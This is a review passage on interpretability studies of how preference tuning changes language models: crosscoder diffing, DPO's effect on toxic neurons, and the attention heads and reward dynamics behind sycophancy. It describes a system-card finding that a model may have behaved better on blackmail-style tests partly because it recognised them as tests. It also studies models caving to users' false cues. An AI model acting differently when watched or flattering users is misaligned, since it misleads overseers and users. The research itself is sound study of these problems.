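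One cause is complete shrinkage, in which the training penalty reduces a concept's vector to zero for one model even though that model represents the concept. Suppose that a concept adds a vector of length 2 to the chat model's activations and one of length 1 to the base model's, that the feature's strength is 1, and that the penalty weight λ is 2. For the chat model, training minimises (2 − n)² + 2n, where n is the learned length, which gives n = 1. For the base model, it minimises (1 − n)² + 2n, which gives n = 0. The crosscoder therefore gives Δ = 1, although the true lengths would give 0.75.

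The other cause, latent decoupling ("latent" is Minder and colleagues' term for a feature), can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. If the concept has length 1 in each model, a single shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty per unit of strength. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature with the same direction also add 2 in total, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which the two features had identical directions.

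Their test for both problems, Latent Scaling, goes back to the activations themselves. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature with direction d′ and finds the number β that makes β·f·d′ fit the base model's activations as closely as possible over many tokens. It then does the same for the chat model and divides the two:

ν = β(base) / β(chat).

A truly chat-specific feature should have a ratio near 0, and a feature equally present in both models should have a ratio near 1. In the shrinkage example, ν is 0.5 even though the crosscoder's base direction has shrunk to zero. Computing the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilds and the part it misses also distinguishes shrinkage from decoupling. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the missed part, whereas with decoupling other features represent it in the rebuilt part.

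The fix is to replace the L1 penalty with a limit on how many features can be active. BatchTopK training keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch, here about 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. This removes the pressure that pushed short directions towards zero, and a duplicated concept now uses two of the allowed activations instead of one. Most of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge. A count of "new" features from an L1 crosscoder may therefore be unreliable unless the features have been checked this way.

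### What survives in the chat model

The surviving features are fairly easy to interpret. One is active when the user states something false. Others respond to jokes, requests for a particular length of answer, or questions that lack necessary information. A feature for questions about personal experience reaches 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" Several features concern refusals, each with a different trigger. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, and another responds to stereotypes. The stereotype feature reaches 48 on a message about disliking French people but stays at zero on a request for bomb-making instructions.

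Minder and colleagues tested whether such features matter for behaviour by adding the chat directions of selected features to the base model's activation at layer 13, then running the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token predictions and the real chat model's. Over roughly the first nine tokens of a response, adding the higher-Δ half of the 3,176 most chat-specific BatchTopK features reduced the divergence by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, features with a high Δ did no better than those with a lower one.

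But the dictionary misses a lot. Adding all of its features closed 78% of the gap in the opening tokens but only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, transferring only what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct did slightly better than transferring everything it reconstructed. The features therefore explain how the chat model begins an answer well, but explain how it continues much less well.

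Much of the difference also involves the chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where each turn in a conversation begins and ends. About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on those tokens. Minder and colleagues built a hybrid that used the chat model's activations at the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. It did at least as well as the hybrid with the most chat-specific features. A before-and-after comparison can therefore find many features that have more to do with taking part in a conversation than with labellers' preferences.

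A crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept the model learned during tuning from an old one that now activates in new situations, as Minder and colleagues point out. They studied only the middle layers of small models.

### Comparing models of different architecture

Crosscoders can compare models with different architectures, but they tend to find shared features even where a difference would be more informative. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Even the 500 features most biased towards Llama had on average 11% of their total decoder length in Qwen.

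Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides its dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B, and shared features. The A features have no decoder for model B, so they receive no training signal from B's reconstruction error. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, this design found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it generally also produced more false alarms. The researchers consider the extra false alarms worth accepting in a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking one too many.

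For real models, the researchers needed a test of exclusivity that didn't rely on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature's direction, and steered each model with its version of the direction. They counted the feature as exclusive if a language model judged the resulting behaviours to be different. The dedicated features scored higher on this test than the most extreme features of a standard crosscoder.

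The best-known example is a feature in Qwen3-8B for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it let the model discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements. Amplifying a Llama feature for American exceptionalism produced claims of US superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. A third feature, found in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, is for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Amplifying it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

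These results are fairly repeatable. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that the Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs of the method and the American feature in four. However, a single comparison can flag thousands of features, few of which may matter. Two unrelated models also differ in their pretraining data and in every later stage, and the method doesn't identify where a feature came from. Other variants, such as Delta-Crosscoder, target narrower changes, and their main tests use deliberately planted quirks.

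### Which stage made the difference?

Comparisons between base and chat models are often cited as evidence about preference tuning, but they also leave a feature's origin unclear, because a chat model has been through SFT as well as preference optimisation. Gemma's refusal features could come from SFT examples in which an assistant declines a request, and the features for template tokens could come from any stage that uses the template. To attribute a feature to preference optimisation, researchers need to compare the tuned model with the model from just before that stage.

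Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compare SFT with reinforcement learning by applying both to the same base model with the same mathematics data. They trained one crosscoder with a decoder for each of the three models, then calculated each model's share of a feature's total decoder length. SFT produced many features that belonged almost entirely to the SFT model, while reinforcement learning produced far fewer such features. The SFT features also appeared early in training. The 50 most SFT-specific features at one checkpoint were often still in the top 50 at later ones, whereas for reinforcement learning the lists at neighbouring checkpoints hardly overlapped until near the end.

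This is only indirect evidence about preferences, because the reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers to mathematics problems. The crosscoder also uses the L1 penalty, but the penalty applied to all three models, so it probably doesn't explain by itself why SFT has more exclusive features than reinforcement learning. It could still exaggerate the contrast by making features that are only weaker in the other models seem absent.

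Shi and colleagues also looked for features that help the reinforcement-learning model on tasks other than mathematics, using questions that this model got right and the base model got wrong. In the smaller of their two Qwen models, switching off 50 features made the trained model fail on between 14% and 46% of these questions, and amplifying them made the base model succeed on between 21% and 38%. Selecting questions this way favours the result, because the trained model's score starts at 100% and can only fall, while the base model's starts at zero and can only rise. Repeating the interventions on random features would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen ones.

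A before-and-after comparison usually involves one training run, and another run of the same recipe might have changed different things. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how much this matters. They applied SAEs trained on the base model Qwen3-1.7B to every version of it, recorded which features in layer 14 tend to be active together with which features in layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest links for each model. They defined the distance between two models as the share of links found in either model that appear in only one of them.

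| Training | Distance between two reruns | Distance from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 |
| GRPO and a close variant, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 |

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. SFT models were clearly further from the base model than from each other. DPO models were about as far from the base model as from each other, and only one of the four DPO runs was further from the base than the largest distance between any two reruns. At 12 and 60 steps, three of the four exceeded that distance.

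DPO may still have changed something. The difference between two reruns includes chance variation from both, while the difference between a run and the base model includes chance variation from only one, plus any change common to all runs. A common change about as large as the chance variation could therefore easily go unnoticed. The training was also light, since it adjusted only a small add-on with 0.37% as many parameters as the model, and DPO's learning rate was a tenth of SFT's. Chen and colleagues therefore describe this as a comparison of two recipes. They also show that, under their assumptions, four reruns can't give a p-value below 1/5 against the base model, however large the effect appears. After 20 SFT runs, all of which fell outside the range of the reruns, this bound dropped to 1/21.

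Their measurements on Tulu 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage, suggest that DPO has a larger effect at full scale. The base and SFT models shared 67% of their links, and the SFT and DPO models shared 80%. The final reinforcement-learning stage changed much less, with 91% or 96% of links shared, depending on the algorithm. There is only one public run of the SFT and DPO stages, so it is unknown how much of these differences a rerun would reproduce. If this run is representative, a comparison of base and chat models mostly reflects the effect of SFT, but DPO also has a considerable effect.

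The effects of the training stages also can't be separated by simple subtraction. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracks how DPO and reinforcement learning changed behaviours that Tulu 3 models had already learned from their SFT data. These later stages sometimes strengthened the behaviours and sometimes weakened them, without a pattern that the researchers could predict, but generally didn't remove them. A habit in the finished model may therefore have started in SFT, with the preference data changing only its strength.

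### Six preference methods on three models

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this confound in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* by starting from models that already follow instructions. They tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B on versions of UltraFeedback with DPO, SimPO and four other methods. Two of the four, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO, are forms of reinforcement learning. The third, KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), needs only individual responses labelled as desirable or undesirable. The fourth, ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss, so its results still combine the effects of SFT and preference tuning.

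The clearest results come from linear probes. For each pair of responses, the researchers subtracted the model's activation on the rejected response from its activation on the chosen one. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the resulting vector from its negative. The table gives the accuracy at each model's best layer.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
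| before tuning | 84.4% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| KTO | 95.8% | 97.0% | 92.2% |
| GRPO | 94.6% | 94.8% | 81.8% |
| PPO | 84.7% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| SimPO | 84.6% | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| DPO | 80.3% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| ORPO | 78.6% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

KTO and GRPO made it easier to read off which response was preferred. PPO and SimPO changed almost nothing, and DPO and ORPO made it harder in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM.

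A probe measures whether information is available in a simple form, not whether the model uses it, so these results don't rank how well the models learned the preferences. Llama's average MT-Bench score rose slightly after DPO, from 6.33 to 6.45, although the probe's accuracy fell. After ORPO, Llama's score dropped to 2.12 and Qwen's fell from 7.35 to 5.41. ORPO used ten times the learning rate of DPO, KTO and SimPO, so its probe results may reflect a damaged model more than anything particular to its objective.

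Sinha and colleagues' explanations don't fit their own set-up very well. They say the probe's accuracy fell under DPO and ORPO because these methods directly use the difference in log-probability between the two responses, and they group SimPO with methods that improve the policy iteratively. But SimPO's loss function also compares the log-probabilities of two fixed responses, and the probe's accuracy didn't change under SimPO. They say KTO succeeded because it penalises undesirable responses more heavily than it rewards desirable ones, but their appendix lists a weight of 1 for both.

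The data may also have differed between the probes. The appendix describes the probe's pairs as samples from the "corresponding" UltraFeedback split, which could mean each method's own version of the dataset. KTO's version contains separately labelled responses instead of pairs, so its probe may have performed a different task. The comparison would be more convincing if it used the same pairs for every model and several training runs per method, especially since reruns of DPO differed so much in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

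The SAE results are weaker still. Sinha and colleagues selected one "anchor" feature per model, the one with the highest average activation on ordinary content words, and measured how strongly it fired after each kind of tuning. It fired less strongly after ORPO in Llama and Qwen. But one feature out of thousands is weak evidence about a model's preferences, and a high average activation makes a feature common without making it important. Sinha and colleagues also report that the feature's median activation in Qwen fell by 400%, which is impossible because the activation is never negative. They may mean a fourfold fall.

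The anchor features' numbers are also inconsistent with the stated size of the dictionary. The main text and appendix both give the size as 4,096 features, but the three anchor features are numbered 15132, 6910 and 10154. These numbers would fit the paper's larger crosscoders, which are eight times the width of the model, but nothing in the paper connects them. The features could come from a different SAE than the one described.

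The SAEs were reportedly trained on only 200,000 tokens. At 2,048 tokens per batch, that is about 98 steps, fewer than the 100 steps over which the learning rate was supposed to rise to its maximum. By comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoders on 100 million pairs of tokens. The SAEs nevertheless explain over 90% of the variance in 16 of the 18 models listed, which is surprisingly good for such a short run. The stated number of tokens may be wrong, but a reader cannot tell which of the figures to trust.

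According to the crosscoder analysis, DPO rotates shared features away from their original directions, while ORPO mostly weakens them. This conclusion depends on sorting features by the tuned model's share of their total decoder length. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, a feature counts as "aligned-only" once that share reaches 0.5, which means its decoder lengths in the two models are equal. Minder and colleagues' threshold for chat-only features corresponds to a share of about 0.83. In the same 17 comparisons, the listed lower limit for shared features is above the upper limit. About 95% of the crosscoder features were dead, meaning they never activated, and the crosscoders for different methods often covered different layers.

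The probe results are worth following up, and they show that tuning methods can change a model's internals in quite different ways, even when the training data is similar. The claims about rotated and weakened features need a new analysis before anyone relies on them.

### Feature comparisons across the training of deployed models

Frontier developers can compare private checkpoints from the middle of training. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes such a comparison for a model released in September 2025. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot and checked that the SAE worked about equally well on others. Anthropic then compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model and ranked features by how much their average activation had changed on several sets of prompts.

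The most striking changes appeared on tests that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by giving it an opportunity to blackmail somebody. Features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text were among those that increased most. On one set of tests, Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts, so the increase there can't come from the model writing that it suspects a test. The features that decreased notably include one for mystical, often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs.

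The final model might therefore have behaved better on the tests because it had become less inclined to misbehave, or because it had become better at recognising artificial scenarios. Anthropic tried to separate these explanations by suppressing the directions associated with tests and fiction. On 100 prompts where the unmodified model never misbehaved, suppressing some of these directions raised the rate of misbehaviour to as much as 8% or 9%, while suppressing ten random features left it at zero. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous version, misbehaved about 11% of the time. Suppressing the directions had a smaller effect on a test of research sabotage and none on a test about financial crimes. Recognising tests therefore seems to account for part of the improvement, and Anthropic concludes that the model had also improved in other ways.

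The changes on other prompts relate more directly to preference tuning. On ordinary chat questions, the features that increased the most were largely about the format of the conversation, much as in Gemma. On prompts that invite sycophancy, features for technical explanation and encyclopaedic content increased. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain facts instead of reliably agreeing, which fits its lower sycophancy in behavioural tests. But the feature with the second-largest increase on those prompts was labelled "Helpful, accommodating assistant responses", which could equally support the opposite interpretation. An automated system produced most of the labels, and Anthropic reports no steering experiment on the sycophancy features.

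The comparison covers most of post-training at once, so it doesn't show whether preference optimisation caused any of these changes. Anthropic could presumably find out by comparing snapshots from before and after a single stage.

Later Anthropic reports use related tools but also describe practical difficulties. Researchers tried SAE features alongside other interpretability methods in the alignment assessment for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, published in February 2026. In June, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and that many features concern syntax or word choice and have no bearing on safety. The Claude Sonnet 5 system card reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

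An update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Anthropic suggests that comparing the updated model with the previous version using the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder might have revealed the change before release, but the method had not yet been applied to frontier models when Anthropic made this suggestion.

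## Does preference tuning build new mechanisms or adjust old ones?

Comparing features before and after tuning shows what has changed inside a model, but not how the model produces its new behaviour. A model that stops swearing might have lost the neurons that made it swear, gained a filter that catches swear words, or kept all its old mechanisms and learned to activate them less often. Researchers have studied this most closely for toxic language, which DPO can reduce, and sycophancy, which sometimes increases during post-training.

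### The toxic neurons stay in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters. Each neuron in its MLP blocks has two vectors. The key vector kᵢ determines when the neuron is active, and the value vector vᵢ is what it adds to the residual stream. For an input x, the block's output is

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …, with mᵢ = g(kᵢ · x),

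where g is a fixed curve that keeps large positive values and flattens negative ones to nearly zero.

To find neurons that promote toxicity, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell toxic online comments from harmless ones. The probe was 94% accurate, and its weights give a direction t in activation space. The neurons whose value vectors lie closest to t mostly promote swear words and insults. Subtracting a multiple of just one of these value vectors in the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text.

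DPO lowered GPT-2's toxicity score to 0.208. In the preference pairs, both responses continue a sentence from Wikipedia. The chosen one is GPT-2's normal continuation, and the rejected one is what GPT-2 wrote while the researchers used the toxicity probe to push its activations towards toxicity. Training hardly changed the weights, with a cosine similarity between old and new above 0.99 throughout the network, including the toxic neurons' keys and values. Yet those neurons were less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that many tiny changes in earlier layers add up to an offset that moves the residual stream away from the regions where the toxic neurons switch on.

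The researchers were surprised that most value vectors in the earlier layers had moved in the *opposite* direction to the offset. These shifts still contribute to the offset because GPT-2's curve g gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation instead of zero, and multiplying a shift by a negative number reverses its direction. The offset therefore comes largely from neurons that are almost off.

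To confirm that the model could still produce toxic text after DPO, the researchers made the key vectors of seven toxic neurons ten times longer. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had before the change. The toxic neurons can therefore still produce toxic text. However, the test doesn't measure how much of DPO's effect came from reducing their activity, because strengthening them tenfold might have raised toxicity however DPO had worked.

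### How much do those neurons explain?

Yang and colleagues made that measurement in four models trained on the same pairs. They applied the between-model patching described earlier to the 256 neurons whose value vectors lie closest to the toxicity direction. The toxicity scores in the table come from a different classifier than Lee and colleagues' scores.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
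|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

So quietening the toxic neurons accounts for at most a quarter of the effect, and for very little of it in two of the larger models. To find the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's contribution to the toxicity direction had changed:

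Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ before DPO − mᵢvᵢ after DPO) · t/‖t‖.

A positive Δᵢ means that the neuron writes less toxicity than it did before tuning. The value vectors barely change, so almost all of Δᵢ comes from changes in the activations. In each model, between 52% and 58% of all MLP neurons had a positive Δᵢ, and the rest wrote more toxicity than before. The overall reduction in toxicity is the net effect of many small shifts in opposite directions, which partly cancel.

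A neuron's contribution to toxicity can fall in four ways, depending on whether its value vector points along or against the toxicity direction t and whether its activation is positive or slightly negative. The numbers below are invented to show the signs.

| Value vector's component along t | Activation before → after | Toxicity written before → after |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 2.0 → 1.6 | 1.00 → 0.80 |
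| +0.5 | −0.10 → −0.14 | −0.05 → −0.07 |
| −0.5 | 2.0 → 2.4 | −1.00 → −1.20 |
| −0.5 | −0.14 → −0.10 | 0.07 → 0.05 |

The account based on toxic neurons covers only the group in the first row. In Llama, the four groups are about the same size. In GPT-2, 90% of the neurons with a positive Δᵢ belong to the two groups with negative activations, and only 7% belong to the first group.

Patching all four groups together reproduced between 85% and 121% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. One would expect this selection to match or beat DPO, because it includes every neuron that moved in the helpful direction, more than half of the total, while the neurons that moved in the unhelpful direction keep their old activations. Δᵢ also measures only what a neuron writes directly along a direction taken from the last layer, so it misses effects that pass through later layers, as linear attribution does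 in reward models.

Yang and colleagues ran a better test of the idea without using the DPO model. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons in the original models by 1% each, with the sign depending on the direction of each neuron's value vector. Toxicity fell to DPO's level in Llama and below it in the other three models, though the text resembled real Wikipedia continuations less than DPO's did. Tiny changes to a large part of the network are therefore enough to reduce toxicity at least as much as DPO does.

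Both studies found that DPO leaves the mechanisms for producing toxic text in place. It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary preference tuning, which rewards many traits at once. The preference pairs in these studies differ mainly in one trait, because the researchers made the rejected responses by steering along a toxicity direction. Toxicity also may not be a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, most neurons pointed along some and against others, so the division into four groups no longer worked.

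Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are small and widespread because the KL penalty discourages any weight from moving far. However, the penalty applies directly to output probabilities, not weights, and a small learning rate would also keep the weights close to where they began. Repeating the experiment with SimPO, which has no reference model, would help separate these explanations.

There is some evidence of the same pattern outside toxicity. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, studied three tasks: answering from a supplied text that contradicts the model's memory, writing film reviews with a given sentiment, and summarising. They zeroed one attention head or MLP block at a time and measured how far this moved the model towards or away from the preferred behaviour. On the same input, some components supported the behaviour while others opposed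 it. DPO rearranged these effects considerably and could weaken the opposing ones, but some opposing effects remained. In a few cases, changing a single component reversed the outcome.

### The heads behind sycophantic answers

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) investigated a simple form of sycophancy in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue. In some prompts, the user said "I think the answer is B" when B was wrong. Others falsely indicated that the model had already chosen a wrong option, included an irrelevant remark about a wrong option, or included a worked example that gave the same question the wrong label. A model caves if it answers correctly without the cue but picks the cued option with it. The chat models caved to all four kinds of cue, at rates from 4% to 98%.

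Researchers looked for the attention heads responsible by replacing their outputs at the last token of the prompt with their outputs from the same question without the cue. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, replacing the outputs of eight heads restored the correct answer in 92%, 85% and 69% of the cases where the model had given in to the cue. Random sets of eight heads restored it in at most 8%. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the best eight heads restored it in only 44%, so the mechanism is more spread out in that model. In Gemma-2-2B, seven heads restored it in 80%, but only for suggested answers.

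The different cues mostly work through the same heads. Gupta and colleagues selected heads using three kinds of cue, tested them on the fourth, and still reversed 60% to 98% of the changed answers in the two models they studied.

They then tested whether fine-tuning had created these heads' behaviour. In a fine-tuned model, they restored the pretrained query and output weights of six of the heads, which help to determine what a head attends to and what it writes. If fine-tuning had taught the heads to follow cues, this should have reduced caving. In the SFT version of Tulu 3, caving instead went from 80% to between 81% and 82%. Transplants can have large effects in this set-up, since copying the first 12 SFT layers into the pretrained model raised its caving from 21% to 90%. But a transplanted head still receives its input from the fine-tuned layers around it, so the six-head result shows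 only that the difference in caving between the pretrained and fine-tuned models doesn't lie in those particular weights.

The pretrained models also abandon correct answers when given the cue, which is stronger evidence that the mechanism predates preference tuning. Earlier comparisons could easily miss this because they tested both models in chat format. Most pretrained models weren't trained on that format and rarely answer correctly in it, so they have few correct answers to abandon. The table shows how often each version abandoned its answer on questions that both answered correctly without the cue.

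| Model | Pretrained, plain text | Fine-tuned, plain text | Pretrained, chat | Fine-tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.9% | 62.4% | 0.0% | 62.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 24.8% | 7.8% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |

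Fine-tuning appears to create caving in four of the six models when they are tested in chat format. In plain text, it clearly reduces caving in four of the six, and only OLMo-2 caves more after tuning. That increase is not significant when the researchers score the text the model writes instead of its probabilities for the option letters.

### Two hundred ordinary examples

A small amount of fine-tuning can make a pretrained model follow cues in chat format, even when the training examples contain no cues. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on 200 generic assistant examples from Tulu 3's SFT data, and the resulting models caved on 86% to 94% of the test items. Fine-tuning on 200 coding examples raised caving to about the same level. The full SFT model, trained on 939,000 examples, caved on 80%. In the models tuned on generic examples, patching the eight heads found in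 Meta's own chat model undid 54% to 73% of the changed answers, so the new behaviour depends largely on the old heads.

The pretrained model can be made to cave more often without fine-tuning. Placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised its caving rate from 22% to 69%. On a fixed set of other questions, this effect depended on the chat format, which was tested by removing the user and assistant roles from the same text. Among the questions the model answered correctly after both versions, it caved on 46% with the roles and on none without them. Adding a single direction to the activations in one early layer also produced as much caving as SFT.

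These results suggest that a model can become sycophantic in chat without anyone rewarding agreement. Learning to converse seems to be enough for it to start using the heads in chat.

### Later training strengthens the effect

Gupta and colleagues then compared the DPO checkpoints of Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 with the final models. They measured susceptibility, which is how much a cue raises the probability of the wrong option. It was higher in the final model in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of those increases were statistically significant. The largest increase was 0.116, on arithmetic questions with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, where the last stage had changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8-billion-parameter model.

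To locate the change, the researchers ran the DPO model and the final model with each other's attention patterns from the same prompt, swapping them in the six layers just below the heads that attend to the cued letter. They measured how much of the difference in susceptibility each swap closed. For example, if the DPO model's susceptibility were 0.30 and the final model's 0.40, a swap that raised the DPO model to 0.37 would close 70% of the difference. On new questions with suggested answers, the swap closed between 61% and 73% of the difference in the smaller models of both families, whichever model received the other's patterns.

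The controls took two attempts. In Tulu, some random sets of six layers moved the difference just as much, so the experiment failed the specificity test the researchers had set. Those sets turned out to include a layer with one of the main cue-following heads. A second round used 20 random sets per model family that avoided such layers, and none moved the difference by as much as 30%. In all, the researchers list 13 preset predictions or thresholds that their results didn't meet. It is good that they report these misses, which are a reason to treat the exact percentages with some caution.

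However, this last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, not preference tuning. A program checks whether the model's answer is correct. It is surprising that rewarding correct answers made the model easier to mislead. The swap shows where the change acts, but not why training produced it.

There is little evidence on DPO itself. The 13 tests all start from the DPO checkpoint, so they can't show what DPO did. The only direct comparison is for Zephyr, a model based on Mistral-7B whose training ends with DPO. Its susceptibility rose by 0.054 during SFT, which was significant, and by another 0.049 during DPO, which was not significant with 100 questions. The two estimates are so close that the DPO test was probably too noisy to detect an effect, and it doesn't show that there was none.

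The heads also matter much less when models answer open trivia questions after the user has stated a wrong belief than they do in multiple choice. Patching them reversed 15.6% of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2B and 7.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 7.1% and 5.4% for the best random sets of heads. Patching had a larger effect when models gave up a correct answer after the user objected, reversing 75% of these retractions in Gemma and 44% in Llama. Such retractions are close to the behaviour that increased when Olmo 3 went through DPO, so the same kind of mechanism may be involved, but the experiments didn't include Olmo 3.

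### Do raters teach models to agree?

The more familiar explanation of sycophancy is that models learn it from human preferences. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes each response pair in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF with 23 features and uses them to predict which response people preferred. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, which is about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Other things being equal, people preferred responses that matched the user's beliefs.

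Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what such a preference would do in training. They start from the exact solution of the reinforcement-learning problem, which multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Let A be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The rate of agreement then changes by

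Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z(x),

where the covariance is over the starting policy's responses. If the optimisation is weak, meaning that β is large, this is approximately

(1/β) · p(1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting),

where p is the rate at which the starting policy agrees.

Optimisation strengthens or weakens a tendency the policy already has, depending on which responses the reward favours. Suppose the starting policy agrees 20% of the time, agreeing responses all score 0.1 higher than correcting ones, and β = 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, from 0.25 to 0.68, so the model agrees 40% of the time. If it had started at 1%, the same reward would raise agreement to only 2.7%. If correcting responses scored 0.1 higher instead, agreement would fall from 20% to about 8%.

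The gap in reward comes from the labels. Shapira and colleagues show that if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the gap has the same sign as the average log-odds with which labellers prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. This average can favour correction even when labellers prefer agreement more often. For example, if 60% of labellers prefer the agreeing response in nine out of ten comparisons and 99% prefer the correction in the tenth, the average log-odds are (9 × 0.405 − 4.595)/10, or about −0.09, so the reward favours correction.

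For each of a set of factual questions, they then used public reward models to score 64 responses that agreed with a user's mistaken belief and 64 that corrected it. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Generating more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those questions and decreased it on the others. Optimising against these reward models therefore makes a misinformed user more likely to hear agreement on a large minority of questions, even though correction scores higher on most.

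Newer studies of preference data find a weaker and less consistent preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that preferred responses in Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment are only somewhat more validating on average, and that ties are common. The differences are often largest where agreeing is the right thing to do. Training on Dolci's preference pairs increased sycophancy, although the pairs contain no obvious examples of it. Blank and colleagues found agreement in 5.93% of Dolci's chosen responses and 6.41% of its rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

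The simplest version of the amplification account is hard to reconcile with Dolci, whose labels appear to favour correction and so should have produced a reward against agreement. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data and a reward that can take any value for any response, but a real model has to generalise from a limited number of pairs and can pick up the habits of whichever model wrote the chosen responses.

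The two explanations of sycophancy are otherwise more compatible than they look. The amplification result requires the starting policy to agree at least some of the time, and Gupta and colleagues found attention heads that would make it do so. Their experiments show how a model can follow a misleading cue, and Shapira and colleagues' mathematics shows when a reward will make it do so more often. But raters can't fully explain sycophancy, because pretrained models give in without any preference training, 200 generic examples are enough to make this behavior appear in chat, and rewards unrelated to raters' opinions can strengthen it.

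### Is the change in one place?

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) reports that preference tuning acts mainly through a single middle layer. Chaudhury copied activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into the pretrained model, one layer at a time, and measured how much each change favoured the chosen response in 80 pairs from Anthropic's data. He then used the difference between the two models' activations at each layer to predict this gain with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. Only layer 8 of the 16 had a nonzero coefficient.

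This is weak evidence. Chaudhury acknowledges that it comes from one pair of models and a small part of one dataset. The text also says the tuned model was produced by supervised fine-tuning, while the main chart labels it as DPO, so the comparison may not concern preference tuning at all. The coefficient is −0.18, so a larger difference at layer 8 went with a smaller gain. LASSO also tends to keep one of several closely related predictors and drop the others, and differences at neighbouring layers are likely to be closely related, so the selection of a single layer is little reason to think the others don't matter. A layer's activations also include the effects of all earlier layers, so even a real peak at layer 8 wouldn't show that training had changed the weights there.

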